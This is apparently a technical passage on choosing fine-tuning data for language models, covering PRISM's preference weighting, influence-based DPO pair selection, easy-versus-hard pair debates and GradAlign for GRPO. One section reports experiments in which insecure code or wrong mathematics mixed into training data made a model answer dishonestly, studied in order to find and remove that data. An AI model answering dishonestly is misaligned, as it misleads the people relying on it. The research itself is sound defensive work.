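A value of one half means that both responses are equally likely per token under the model. Suppose the chosen response has 20 tokens and a log-likelihood of −20, and the rejected one has 10 tokens and a log-likelihood of −15. Their averages are −1 and −1.5 per token, so p̄ is 0.37 for the chosen response and 0.22 for the rejected one, and π is 0.62. Without the length correction, π would be below 0.01, strongly favoring the rejected response because it is shorter.

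π equals σ(Ḡ), where Ḡ is the gap between the two per-token log-likelihoods. Unlike the implicit reward margin, Ḡ isn't measured relative to a fixed copy of the model, so π can differ from one half before any training.

Averaging over tokens keeps π close to one half for most pairs of long answers. A π of 0.9 requires the chosen response's typical token to be nine times as probable as the rejected one's. That ratio can easily occur with one-letter answers, but two fluent essays might differ by only 0.2 in average log-probability per token, which gives a π of 0.55. PRISM's weights should therefore matter most on tasks with short answers and make little difference on open-ended writing.

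Lin and colleagues derive the weighting from a reward. For each pair, they take the KL divergence between a distribution that always picks the rejected response and the model's own preference, which gives the chosen response probability π and the rejected one 1 − π. It simplifies to

reward = −log(1 − π) = log(1 + e^Ḡ)

The reward is close to zero when the model strongly prefers the rejected response and grows without limit as π approaches 1. Its slope with respect to Ḡ is exactly π. The gradient of Ḡ is the preference direction, with each response's gradient averaged over its tokens. The average reward over all pairs therefore rises fastest along

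average of π (g_chosen − g_rejected)

PRISM's weight follows from its choice of reward. This reward equals the logistic loss of the same pair with its labels reversed, so PRISM in effect selects data that would lower the probability the model assigns to the reversed labels. In ProDS, pairs in the avoid group get a similar weight, σ(m), because their labels are reversed too.

PRISM scores each candidate by

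s(z) = g_zᵀ H⁻¹ g_target

where H is the Hessian of the training loss. The inverse reduces the influence of directions in which the loss curves steeply. If the target is (1, 1) and the curvatures are 10 and 1, a candidate (1, 0) scores 0.1 and a candidate (0, 1) scores 1, though their plain dot products are equal. Lin and colleagues approximate the inverse and, unlike ProDS, don't divide by the length of the candidate's gradient.

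Anyone implementing the formula should check its signs. In the published version, g_z and g_target are both gradients of losses, so the minus signs cancel and a high score means that training on the candidate raises the reward. A step towards the target behaviour goes against g_target, but the proof comparing update directions steps along g_target, which would lower the reward. Reversing the step fixes this without changing the result of the comparison.

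### What PRISM's theorems prove

The theorem about scores states that s(z) is the rate at which the average reward rises when training gives candidate z slightly more weight. The rate for a set of candidates is the average of their individual rates. Choosing the m candidates with the highest scores therefore gives the largest estimated gain of any set of that size.

This is the standard influence-function argument applied to a new target quantity. It assumes that the model is at a minimum of its training loss on the pool and that H is positive definite, which means the loss curves upwards in every direction. A model that hasn't trained on the pool isn't at such a minimum, so the score is a heuristic when used to choose new training data. The theorem also covers only a tiny change in weight.

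The other theorem compares PRISM's weighting with equal weights. For a step of fixed size, measured using H, PRISM's direction raises the reward at least as much as the equally weighted direction. Suppose two target pairs have preference directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with π values of 0.9 and 0.1. Up to a common factor, PRISM's direction is (0.9, 0.1) and the equally weighted one is (1, 1). If the curvature is the same in every direction, the equally weighted step achieves 78% of the gain from PRISM's step, because the cosine between the two directions is 0.78.

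But PRISM's weighting has this advantage only when measured by PRISM's own reward. The gradient of any function is the direction in which that function rises fastest, so each weighting does best on the reward from which it was derived. Equal weights raise the average log odds Ḡ fastest, and PRISM's direction raises it only 78% as fast. The table gives the weight that follows from each of four quantities a developer might want to raise.

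| Quantity to raise | Weight | At π = 0.1 | At π = 0.5 | At π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds, Ḡ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log probability of the correct order, log π | 1 − π | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Probability of the correct order, π | π (1 − π) | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| PRISM's reward, −log(1 − π) | π | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The standard pairwise logistic loss is −log π, so lowering it weights each pair by 1 − π. In the two-pair example, this gives the direction (0.1, 0.9). PRISM would favor training data that strengthens the preference the model already has, while the logistic loss would favor data that corrects the one it has wrong.

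PRISM's reward can also rise more for a less important improvement. Raising π from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.3 to the reward, slightly more than the 2.2 from raising it from 0.1 to 0.9. Yet the change from 0.1 to 0.9 would correct a wrong preference, while the change from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably leave the model's answer unchanged. Lin and colleagues prove that the share of pairs the model ranks correctly is at most twice the average reward, but this doesn't guarantee that raising the reward will raise the share.

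### Whether to stress pairs the model already ranks correctly

Lin and colleagues defend their weighting on practical grounds, arguing that a small amount of training can strengthen a better response that is already close to what the model would write, while pairs far from the model's current behaviour give weak guidance.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that DPO has difficulty correcting pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. In its examples from a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the hard-to-learn pairs were much longer than the easy ones, which generally had a clearly better chosen response. If a model can't learn from a pair even when trained on it directly, searching a pool for data that would teach the same preference may waste part of the selection budget.

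*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) changes the DPO loss to put less weight on badly misranked pairs. It multiplies the usual loss by p^γ, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct order, measured against its reference copy, and γ is set to 0.05. On AlpacaEval 2.0, this raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-Instruct from 48.2% with DPO to 54.7%, and that of a Mistral model from 20.6% to 22.5%. Putting extra weight on misranked pairs instead gave worse results than DPO.

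This supports reducing the influence of the worst pairs but not PRISM's exact weights. Differentiating the new loss gives a weight of

p^γ (1 − p) (1 + γ log p)

which is 0.61 at p = 0.01, 0.71 at 0.1, 0.47 at 0.5 and 0.10 at 0.9. Liu and colleagues describe this curve as bell-shaped, because it falls on both sides. But a pair at 0.1 still gets seven times the weight of a pair at 0.9, whereas under PRISM it gets one ninth. *FocalPO* is much closer to ordinary DPO than to PRISM.

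Labelling errors provide another argument for PRISM's approach. If a model usually recognises the better response, a mislabelled pair tends to have a low π. Suppose nine correct pairs each have a π of 0.6 and one mislabelled pair has a π of 0.1. The mislabelled pair gets 2% of the total weight under PRISM, 10% under equal weights and 20% under the logistic loss.

However, a correctly labelled pair that the model gets wrong looks the same, so PRISM gives it just as little weight. Such pairs may be the reason the developer wanted to fine-tune the model. With a few dozen target pairs, reading those with a low π, correcting any wrong labels and then using equal weights is better than letting the model's current preferences set the weights. For much larger preference datasets, some methods go further and discard pairs at the extremes.

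### PRISM's ablation

Lin and colleagues tested the weights on Qwen-3-14B in their experiments on removing harmful training data. They mixed either insecure code or incorrect mathematics into the fine-tuning data at four levels, from 1% to 50%, which gave eight settings. In each setting, they ranked the training examples, removed the most suspect ones, fine-tuned the model again and measured how often it answered dishonestly.

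AUROC measures the quality of the ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one. A random ranking would score 0.5, and the full method scored between 0.55 and 0.72. Removing the preference weight lowered AUROC in all eight settings. After retraining, the full method gave the lowest dishonesty rate in seven of the eight settings, compared with versions that lacked either the weight or the paired responses.

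Eight out of eight would be unlikely if the weight made no difference, but the settings aren't independent, since they share one model and two kinds of harmful data. The retraining results are less certain than the rankings. Each dishonesty rate comes from a single run and has a standard error of about three points, assuming a test of 274 questions, which fits the published percentages.

The setting also favours PRISM's weighting. The behaviour being traced is dishonesty, so a high π apparently marks a question on which the model clearly prefers the dishonest response. Lin and colleagues attribute the better rankings to the strength of that preference. A question whose answer changed by chance would probably have a π closer to one half, so the weight may work partly by filtering out noise. When the aim is to teach a model something it gets wrong, a high π means that the model has little left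 to learn from the pair. The ablation doesn't cover that case, and it compares π only with equal weights, not with 1 − π.

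## Choosing among preference pairs for preference training

Many developers follow SFT with DPO, where the candidate examples are preference pairs. Most experiments on choosing these pairs use UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs in its usual form. Some of its labels are wrong, and some of its pairs may teach a particular model nothing new. The one-step estimate still applies, but the candidate's term is now a difference between two gradients, as the target's already was.

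### How training on one pair affects others

For a candidate pair with implicit reward margin m, the influence score is

influence = β² (1 − σ(m)) (g_chosen − g_rejected) · v

where v is the average preference direction of the target set, with each target pair weighted by its own 1 − σ(m). Multiplied by the learning rate, the score estimates how much one DPO step on the candidate would lower the average DPO loss on the target set.

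Suppose a model has two parameters, one for topic and one for quality, and v is (0, 2). A candidate with a gradient difference of (1, 1) and a margin of 0 has a weight of 0.5, so its influence is 0.5 × 2 = 1, leaving out β². Another candidate has a difference of (0, 4), which is larger and better aligned with v, but its margin is already 4. Its weight is therefore 0.018, and its influence is 0.018 × 8 = 0.14. A score near zero can mean that the model has already learned the pair or that the pair has little to do with the target.

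In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the pairs with the highest influence make the best training data. They drew 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback, and used the validation pairs as the target set. After SFT, they trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B with DPO for five passes over the training pairs. At the end of each pass, they scored every training pair's influence, split the pairs into three equal groups by score, and continued training from that checkpoint on each group separately.

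Training on the group with the lowest influence raised the model's test loss and lowered its average test margin below zero, so on average it favoured the rejected responses. The formula predicts this decline for pairs with negative scores, because training on them moves the model opposite to the target direction.

For the group with the highest influence, the test loss fell at first and then rose, while the average test margin kept growing. This can happen when the margins of a few test pairs grow very large while most others shrink. For example, if ten test pairs each have a margin of 0.5, the average loss is 0.47. If two of them rise to 8 and the other eight fall to −0.5, the average margin more than doubles, to 1.2, but the average loss rises to 0.78. Only the middle group steadily lowered the test loss and raised the margin.

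Zhang and colleagues therefore propose the truncated influence function, which keeps a pair only if its influence lies between a lower and an upper threshold. When they repeated the test with overlapping groups that each held 60% of the pairs, the groups with the highest and lowest influence still did worse than the middle one.

### Why the highest scores can mislead

Zhang and colleagues blame the validation labels. Preferences are partly subjective, so the validation direction only approximates what people want. They show that the correlation between measured and true influence falls when some validation labels are wrong, and conclude that the middle of the ranking is more reliable than either end.

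Random noise can't fully explain the result, though. If the correlation is 0.5 and the scores are roughly normal, pairs whose measured scores are two standard deviations above average have true scores that average one standard deviation above. Noise shrinks the top group's advantage but doesn't make that group worse than the middle one.

Interactions between pairs are a more likely cause. The score estimates the effect of one small training step on one pair, but the pairs in the top group all have gradients with a large component in the same direction. Training on them together for many steps may change the model so much that the estimate no longer holds. If so, a developer could also reduce the problem by choosing a more varied set of high-scoring pairs or by stopping earlier. Zhang and colleagues didn't test either remedy.

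### LossDiff and the implicit reward margin

Computing influence for the 5,000 training pairs took almost ten hours with the 1-billion-parameter model, so Zhang and colleagues looked for scores that need no gradients. One of these, LossDiff, uses an auxiliary copy of the model that has had further DPO training on the validation pairs:

LossDiff = loss on the pair under the current model − loss under the auxiliary copy

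If a pair's loss is 0.69 under the current model and 0.55 under the copy, LossDiff is 0.14. If the copy is one small training step away from the current model, LossDiff is proportional to influence by the Taylor expansion. In practice the copy trains for much longer than one step, so the relationship is only approximate. DavIR measures a similar before-and-after difference for SFT data, but it trains on the pool and so has no target.

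The other score is the implicit reward margin itself, measured after a warm-up of one pass over the training pairs. At first sight it should have the opposite relationship to influence, because a large margin reduces a pair's weight. But the same expansion gives

m ≈ β (g_chosen − g_rejected) · (θ − θ_ref)

where θ − θ_ref is the distance the parameters have moved since DPO began. That movement follows the average preference direction of the training pairs, so early in training a large margin marks a pair that agrees with most of the others. LossDiff measures agreement with the validation set, and the margin measures agreement with the training set.

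The measured correlations fit this account. LossDiff's correlation with influence was 0.77 on the Qwen model, and the margin's was 0.67 on the Llama model. By the fifth pass, the margin's correlation had dropped to 0.06, probably because the model had fitted many pairs individually. The margin is therefore useful only after a short warm-up.

The combined rule, LossDiff-IRM, keeps the pairs in the middle range of both scores. Zhang and colleagues usually discard the top and bottom 10% on each score, which leaves 64% of the pairs if the two scores are unrelated. For two of their five models, they kept 52% and 56%. The 52% can't come from these cut-offs, because two rules that each keep 80% of the pairs must have at least 60% of the pairs in common.

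They measured how well each rule reproduced the truncated influence selection by dividing the number of pairs in both selections by the size of the smaller one. After the first pass, the overlap was 0.67 to 0.70 for the single scores and 0.77 to 0.78 for the combination. Much of this overlap could be due to chance, because two random selections would overlap by 0.64 on average if the larger one held 64% of the pool.

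| Model | Exact influence | LossDiff-IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 3 h 17 min | 2 min |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 h 58 min | 5 min |

Data selection with Llama-3.1-8B and 48,908 pairs took 2 hours and 14 minutes. Times are for one H100 processor, and those for LossDiff-IRM cover only the forward passes, not the required training of the auxiliary copy.

Selecting pairs with LossDiff-IRM instead of truncated influence seems to lower quality only slightly. On Pythia-410M, which is small enough to compute exact influence for the full dataset, the model trained on pairs selected by truncated influence won 86.2% of comparisons with the SFT model on AlpacaEval prompts, and the model trained on LossDiff-IRM's pairs won 85.2%.

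### Results on larger models

For the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues held out 12,227 UltraFeedback pairs for validation and selected from the other 48,908. A judge model compared each trained model with its SFT starting point, and a tie counted as half a win. The table gives the percentage win rates on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts after DPO. For a given model, all selected sets are the same size.

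| Model | All pairs | Random | GPT-4 scores | Reward model | LossDiff-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.4 | 75.9 | 81.1 | 83.8 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 63.9 | 64.1 | 63.8 | 69.4 | 71.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 67.1 | 64.0 | 67.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 66.2 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 76.4 |
| Pythia-410M | 73.5 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 80.6 | 85.2 |

LossDiff-IRM also did best on the three other test sets when the researchers trained with DPO. Averaged over all four, it beat training on every pair by 8.8 points with Llama-3.1-8B and by 6.9 points with Qwen3-8B-Base. The paper reports these gains as relative percentages, which are larger. Its figure of 15.14% for Qwen3-8B-Base should be about 11.2%, based on its own results.

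The comparison with reward-model filtering is less demanding than it sounds, because the reward model had only 1.4 billion parameters and a current one would probably choose better pairs. Even so, reward-model filtering did slightly better than LossDiff-IRM on two test sets when Qwen3-8B-Base was trained with SLiC, a method that stops increasing the margin between the two responses in a pair once it reaches a fixed size. One of those test sets, Vicuna-Bench, has only 80 prompts and a standard error of about five points.

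Generating new pairs can also work better than selecting existing ones. RS-DPO samples several responses from the model and uses a reward model to build pairs from them. On AlpacaEval, it scored 74.1% with Qwen3-8B-Base, compared with 71.5% for LossDiff-IRM. With Llama-3.1-8B, however, RS-DPO scored 84.8% and LossDiff-IRM scored 87.1%.

The discarded pairs were poor training data but not mostly harmful. Trained only on them, Llama-3.1-8B still beat its SFT starting point in 61% of AlpacaEval comparisons, and Qwen3-8B-Base in 58%. For the Qwen model, some of the gain may come from training on less data. It scored 67.8% when trained on the 12,227 validation pairs alone, compared with 63.9% when trained on four times as many training pairs.

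With Llama-3.1-8B, LossDiff accounts for most of the improvement. Selecting pairs by LossDiff alone gave 84.4% on AlpacaEval, while selecting by the margin alone gave 77.3%, slightly below training on all the pairs.

### Wrong labels in the validation set

Zhang and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the validation labels and repeated the selection. On AlpacaEval, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 87.1% to 80.4% and Qwen3-8B-Base's from 71.5% to 68.4%, but both models still scored higher than when trained on all pairs. On Vicuna-Bench, the Qwen model scored slightly lower than when trained on all pairs once 20% of the labels were flipped.

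They attribute this robustness to keeping pairs of middling value, but the size of the validation set probably matters more. Randomly flipping 40% of the pairs shrinks their average direction to a fifth of its size, so 12,227 pairs carry about as much information as 490 correct ones, which is still plenty. A target set of 36 pairs with the same error rate would carry only as much information as between one and two correct pairs.

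### How far the best pairs depend on the model

Zhang and colleagues conclude that how useful a preference pair is depends on the model. The pairs they selected for different Pythia models overlapped more with each other than with the pairs they selected for Llama or Qwen.

Other evidence points to a large shared component. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters ten times each, on different subsets of the data. They recorded when each of 300 held-out pairs first gained a lasting margin of at least 0.4. The order in which the models learned the pairs was very similar across runs and across models.

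Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, selected pairs using the margins of three models, two from the Llama 3 family and one from the Gemma 2 family, and trained the same reward model on each selection. Its accuracy on RewardBench ranged from 74.9% to 75.9%. When Gao and colleagues ranked pairs for a 7-billion-parameter model using a 3-billion-parameter one, the result was slightly worse than with the larger model's own ranking. A developer can therefore get a useful first ranking from another model's margins, even if the target model's own margins would work somewhat better.

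### Easy pairs or hard pairs

The two studies reach opposite conclusions about which end of the ranking to keep. Gao and colleagues recommend keeping the easy pairs. They split the dataset in half, train a model with DPO on each half, and measure each model's loss on the half it was not trained on. After three such splits, they average the losses for each pair and keep the 50% of pairs with the lowest average. Compared with DPO on all the data, training on these pairs from UltraFeedback raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 15.1% to 27.1% for a Mistral 7B model and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B.

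Gao and colleagues think hard pairs do damage because they are beyond the model's ability. In support, they found that on a smaller dataset, the best share of pairs to keep rose with model size, from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Wrong labels could also explain the damage, but flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs didn't help. Since flipping every label in that group would also make the correct ones wrong, this test rules out only that most of the hard pairs are mislabelled.

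Qi and colleagues recommend training on hard pairs, which they define as the 10% with the smallest margins under a public model that has already had DPO training. They argue that a small margin m gives a pair a larger weight, 1 − σ(m), and so a stronger training signal. But that weight depends on the margin of the model being trained, which starts at zero for every pair, whatever the public model's margin is.

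The table shows their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that started at 2.6%.

| Dataset | Smallest margins, 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

Selecting pairs with small margins beats random selection by about one point each time. Training on a random tenth of the data works nearly as well as training on all of it, or better, so most of the reduction in data is possible because the datasets are redundant. The selection also lowers accuracy in some areas. A reward model trained on the selected tenth of Skywork judged only 61% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs correctly, compared with 84% when trained on the whole dataset.

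Differences in definition can't explain this disagreement. The held-out loss falls as the margin rises, so on the same scale, Gao and colleagues keep the pairs with the largest margins and Qi and colleagues keep those with the smallest. Both use UltraFeedback, but they differ in the model that supplies the margins, the model they train and the share of pairs they keep. Gao and colleagues report much larger gains, and they saw performance fall as the harder pairs entered training. But Qi and colleagues also tested SDPO, which they describe as favouring pairs with large margins and low reward-model uncertainty. With the same share of the data, 10%, its length-controlled win rate was never higher than that of random selection, and selecting pairs with small margins beat it by 1.3 to 3.1 points. The small share may be part of the reason, since Gao and colleagues found that keeping only the easiest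 pairs also hurts performance.

### Two meanings of the gap

Other parts of the dispute do come from different definitions of difficulty. A reward model's gap measures how much better the chosen response is, while the implicit reward margin measures how far the model being trained has already learned to prefer it. A pair with a large reward gap and a small implicit margin is easy by the first measure and hard by the second.

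Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two into a score they call alignment potential:

alignment potential = |reward gap| − |implicit reward margin|

The implicit margin equals the reward gap at the optimum of the objective from which DPO is derived, so the difference between them estimates how much the model still has to learn from the pair. The second absolute value protects against wrong labels. In one example, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2, while the language model preferred the correct one, with an implicit margin of −5.5. Without the second absolute value, the score would be 11.7, almost seven times the dataset's average. With it, the score is 0.7, below the average of 1.3.

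In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) keep pairs whose implicit margin and reward gap are both large. On UltraFeedback, the two measures were only weakly correlated, and many pairs with a large implicit margin had a negative reward gap. They convert each measure to a probability that the label is correct and combine the probabilities as independent evidence. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.7 combine to 0.84, while 0.9 and 0.2 combine to 0.69, so a pair that both measures moderately support scores higher than one on which they strongly disagree. Training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback gave win rates 3 to 8 points higher than training on all of it. An earlier method, SeRA, also selects pairs by their implicit margins.

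Four invented pairs show how the rules diverge.

| Pair | Reward gap | Implicit margin | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear, not yet learned | 4.0 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| B: clear, already learned | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| C: nearly equal responses | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| D: probably mislabelled | 3.5 | −3.0 | 0.5 |

Ranking the pairs by alignment potential puts A first. Ranking by largest reward gap or largest implicit margin puts B first. Ranking by smallest implicit margin puts D first, because Qi and colleagues use the signed value, so a negative margin counts as very small. Keeping only the pairs with middling implicit margins would select A and C.

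A margin near zero means the model has little preference between the two responses, while a strongly negative margin means it prefers the one labeled as worse. In the second case, either the model or the label may be wrong, as with the pairs to which PRISM gives little weight, so a developer should read a sample of the most negative pairs before keeping or discarding them all.

In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, presented at ICLR 2026, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to settle the question by assuming access to a perfect reward model. They define easy pairs as those with a large reward gap. Easy pairs gave better results than hard ones in reward-model training, in DPO and in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. The advantage was greatest for small models and persisted when the researchers added noise to the rewards. Training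 on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full dataset.

This is good evidence for large reward gaps, but it doesn't settle whether the implicit margin should be large or small. Huang and colleagues also favour large reward gaps, and Wibisono and colleagues would class pair A as easy.

A few studies favour pairs from the middle of the range. AIR, a 2025 analysis of preference datasets, favours moderate reward gaps, and Zhang and colleagues drop pairs at both extremes of the implicit margin. Gao and colleagues also remove the pairs with the most negative margins, but they keep those with the largest, which Zhang and colleagues discard as teaching the model too little or encouraging overfitting.

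### The quality of the chosen response

A large reward gap may help simply because it tends to come with a good chosen response. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. They collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairs of these responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, averaged over three runs. The model's win rate before this training was 12.7%.

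| Chosen | Rejected | UltraFeedback prompts | Open Assistant 2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |

On UltraFeedback prompts, improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response from high to worst added 2.9. Training on pairs of the two best responses worked better than training on pairs of the second-best and the worst, even though the gap between the two best was much smaller.

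A separate test kept the chosen responses the same and swapped only the rejected ones. Widening the average reward gap from 1.9 to 3.5 raised the win rate from 31.6% to 33.0%, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 on another set raised it from 28.4% to 29.2%. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap about the same raised the win rate by 7.1 and 8.7 points. A developer who filters by reward gap alone may therefore discard excellent responses because the rejected ones were also good.

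Pan and colleagues explain the asymmetry by working out which model minimises the DPO loss. If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from distributions π_w and π_l, the optimal model is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × ( π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x) )^(1/β)

Training raises the probability of responses that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected. If a kind of response almost never appears among the chosen, the ratio of its frequency there to its frequency among the rejected is close to zero, whether it makes up 10% or 30% of the rejected. Making the rejected responses worse by including more of that kind therefore changes little.

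A pair doesn't need an excellent chosen response to be useful. On UltraFeedback prompts, training on pairs of a low-ranked response and the worst one raised the model's win rate from 12.7% to 25.8%. Some of those low-ranked responses may have been better than the model's own, so this doesn't prove that the contrast alone caused the gain. On Open Assistant 2 prompts, the same kind of pair raised the win rate by only 2.5 points and lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 74.3 to 66.5.

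High-quality chosen responses also make other improvements more effective. Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of the data with pairs that included on-policy responses, sampled from the model being trained. The win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were high-quality, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were low-quality.

### What the rejected response adds

How much the rejected response contributes depends on where it comes from. For any prompt, the average of g over responses sampled from the model is zero, because the probabilities of all responses add up to one. At the start of DPO, every pair has the same weight, so if the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the model, g_rejected averages to zero, leaving β/2 times the SFT gradient on the chosen responses.

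Pan and colleagues prove that DPO with freshly sampled rejected responses stays close to SFT when β is small. Their experiment on UltraFeedback prompts is consistent with this: DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain SFT on the chosen responses. The same reasoning applies to target pairs for selecting SFT data. If the rejected response is an ordinary sample from the model, the preference direction, averaged over many samples, points the same way as the gradient of the chosen response.

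The result changes when a judge decides which response to reject. If both responses come from the model and the judge picks the better one, the two average gradients still add up to zero, so they are equal and opposite, and each response supplies half of the preference direction. Using only wrong answers as the rejected responses has a similar effect, because wrong answers aren't an ordinary sample of the model's responses.

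In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that the lowest-reward sample becomes a poor choice for the rejected response in a preference pair as the number of samples per prompt grows. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five samples is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 100 is 2.5 below. Such an extreme response may be broken or off topic in a way the model's responses rarely are, so learning to avoid it does little to improve the model's usual answers. A moderately bad response is more like the mistakes the model usually makes.

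The distance between the two texts also matters. DCRM, a measure of pair quality, divides the difference in reward by the difference between the texts. A pair with a reward difference of 2 and 50 differing words scores 0.04, while a pair with a reward difference of 3 and 300 differing words scores 0.01. The first pair has the smaller improvement but makes its cause clearer. In gradient terms, less of the preference direction comes from incidental differences in wording. However, the ratio doesn't measure how good the chosen response is, so two nearly identical bad answers can score highly. A developer should set a minimum quality for the chosen response before ranking pairs by any such ratio, because that response matters so much in Pan and colleagues' experiments.

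## Choosing problems for reinforcement learning from scored answers

A preference pair contains two responses, but in reinforcement learning on mathematics or puzzles, a training example is often just a problem and a final answer, which a checker compares with the model's answer. The model writes its responses during training, so a candidate problem has no gradient until the model has tried to solve it.

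### From scores to a gradient

In GRPO, a common training method, the current model writes k responses to a problem, and a checker or reward model scores them. The method then compares each score with the group's average. Response j gets the weight

Aⱼ = (rⱼ − r̄) / s

where rⱼ is its score, r̄ is the average score and s is the standard deviation of the group's scores. The gradient of the problem is the weighted average of the responses' log-likelihood gradients:

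g_problem = (1/k) Σⱼ Aⱼ gⱼ

A step in this direction makes responses with above-average scores more likely and responses with below-average scores less likely.

Suppose the model answers a problem four times and only the first answer is right, so the average score is 0.25. In the table, the first entry of each gradient stands for the topic and the second for the quality of the reasoning.

| Response | Score | Score minus average | Gradient |
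|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.75 | (4, 1) |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | (3, 0) |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | (4, −1) |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | (5, −2) |

The weighted sum is (0, 1.5). The topic cancels and the difference in reasoning remains. Dividing by k and s changes the length of this vector but not its direction.

If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, every score equals the average, so all the weights are zero and so is the gradient. Such problems are common. When Zhang and colleagues tested LESSER in this setting, a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered each of 5,120 problems 16 times, and only 1,835 produced a nonzero gradient.

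### Many responses instead of two

In the example, the weighted sum is 0.75 times the difference between the right answer's gradient and the average gradient of the three wrong ones. When every response is simply right or wrong, the general formula is

g_problem = √(p(1 − p)) × (average g of right responses − average g of wrong responses)

where p is the share of right responses. With one right and one wrong response, this is half the preference direction. With more, the right responses together take the place of the chosen response, and the wrong ones take the place of the rejected response.

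The labels differ in kind, though, because a judge can pick the better of two wrong answers, while a checker that gives both zero provides no signal. A reward model with finer scores can still score them differently. For example, scores of 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 differ from their average by +0.5, +0.1, −0.3 and −0.3, so training makes the second response slightly more likely.

Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) prove in *GradAlign* that for right-or-wrong scores, g_problem points on average in the direction that raises the model's expected accuracy on that problem fastest. The target is therefore accuracy rather than the loss on a reference answer. With finer scores, dividing by the standard deviation can turn the average g_problem away from the direction of fastest improvement, though the cosine between the two is still 0.98 in their counterexample, which has three possible responses worth 0, 1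 and 3.

The proof covers one problem at a time. In an average over many problems, dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each one counts. With large groups, a problem the model solves 10% of the time gets about 1.7 times as much weight, relative to one it solves half the time, as it would in the gradient of average accuracy.

### GradAlign step by step

GradAlign uses a small, trusted validation set as its target, and repeats the selection throughout training:

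1. The current model answers every validation problem, usually 16 times. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, marks each response right or wrong against the reference answer.
2. The method computes each validation problem's gradient and averages them into a target direction.
3. The model answers each of 5,120 candidate problems in the same way, and the method computes their gradients.
4. The method ranks the candidates by the cosine similarity between their gradients and the target direction.
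5. It keeps the top 25%, or the top 5% when few candidates suit the target.
6. The model trains on the selected problems for ten GRPO steps, with 128 new responses per problem.
7. The updated model starts again from step 1 with a new batch of candidates.

In the standard setting, each round requires 81,920 responses to candidate problems and up to 3,200 to validation problems, in addition to the 163,840 used for training. Yang and colleagues estimate that selection adds about 65% to the computation.

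They compared GradAlign with three other rules: random selection, choosing the problems that the model solves closest to half the time, and LearnAlign, which ranks problems by how well their gradients agree with those of other training problems. The table shows accuracy on separate test problems after 100 training steps, or after 50 for Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target.

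| Training pool and test | Random | Closest to half | LearnAlign | GradAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with half the rewards corrupted; AMC and AIME | 37.2 | 15.2 | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Mixed pool, 12% Countdown; Countdown | 10.4 | 15.2 | 28.2 | 34.0 |
| Web problems; SuperGPQA | 35.5 | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.7 |
| Web problems; TheoremQA | 55.2 | 54.9 | 57.9 | 59.3 |
| Web problems; AMC 2023 | 60.0 | 62.3 | 61.5 | 64.2 |
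| Web problems; AIME 2024–25 | 17.2 | 17.8 | 16.1 | 18.3 |
| Web problems; MMLU-Pro mathematics | 57.1 | 55.1 | 56.6 | 57.9 |

(AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions. The Countdown and MMLU-Pro rows used models with 1.5 billion parameters, and the others used Qwen3-8B-Base.)

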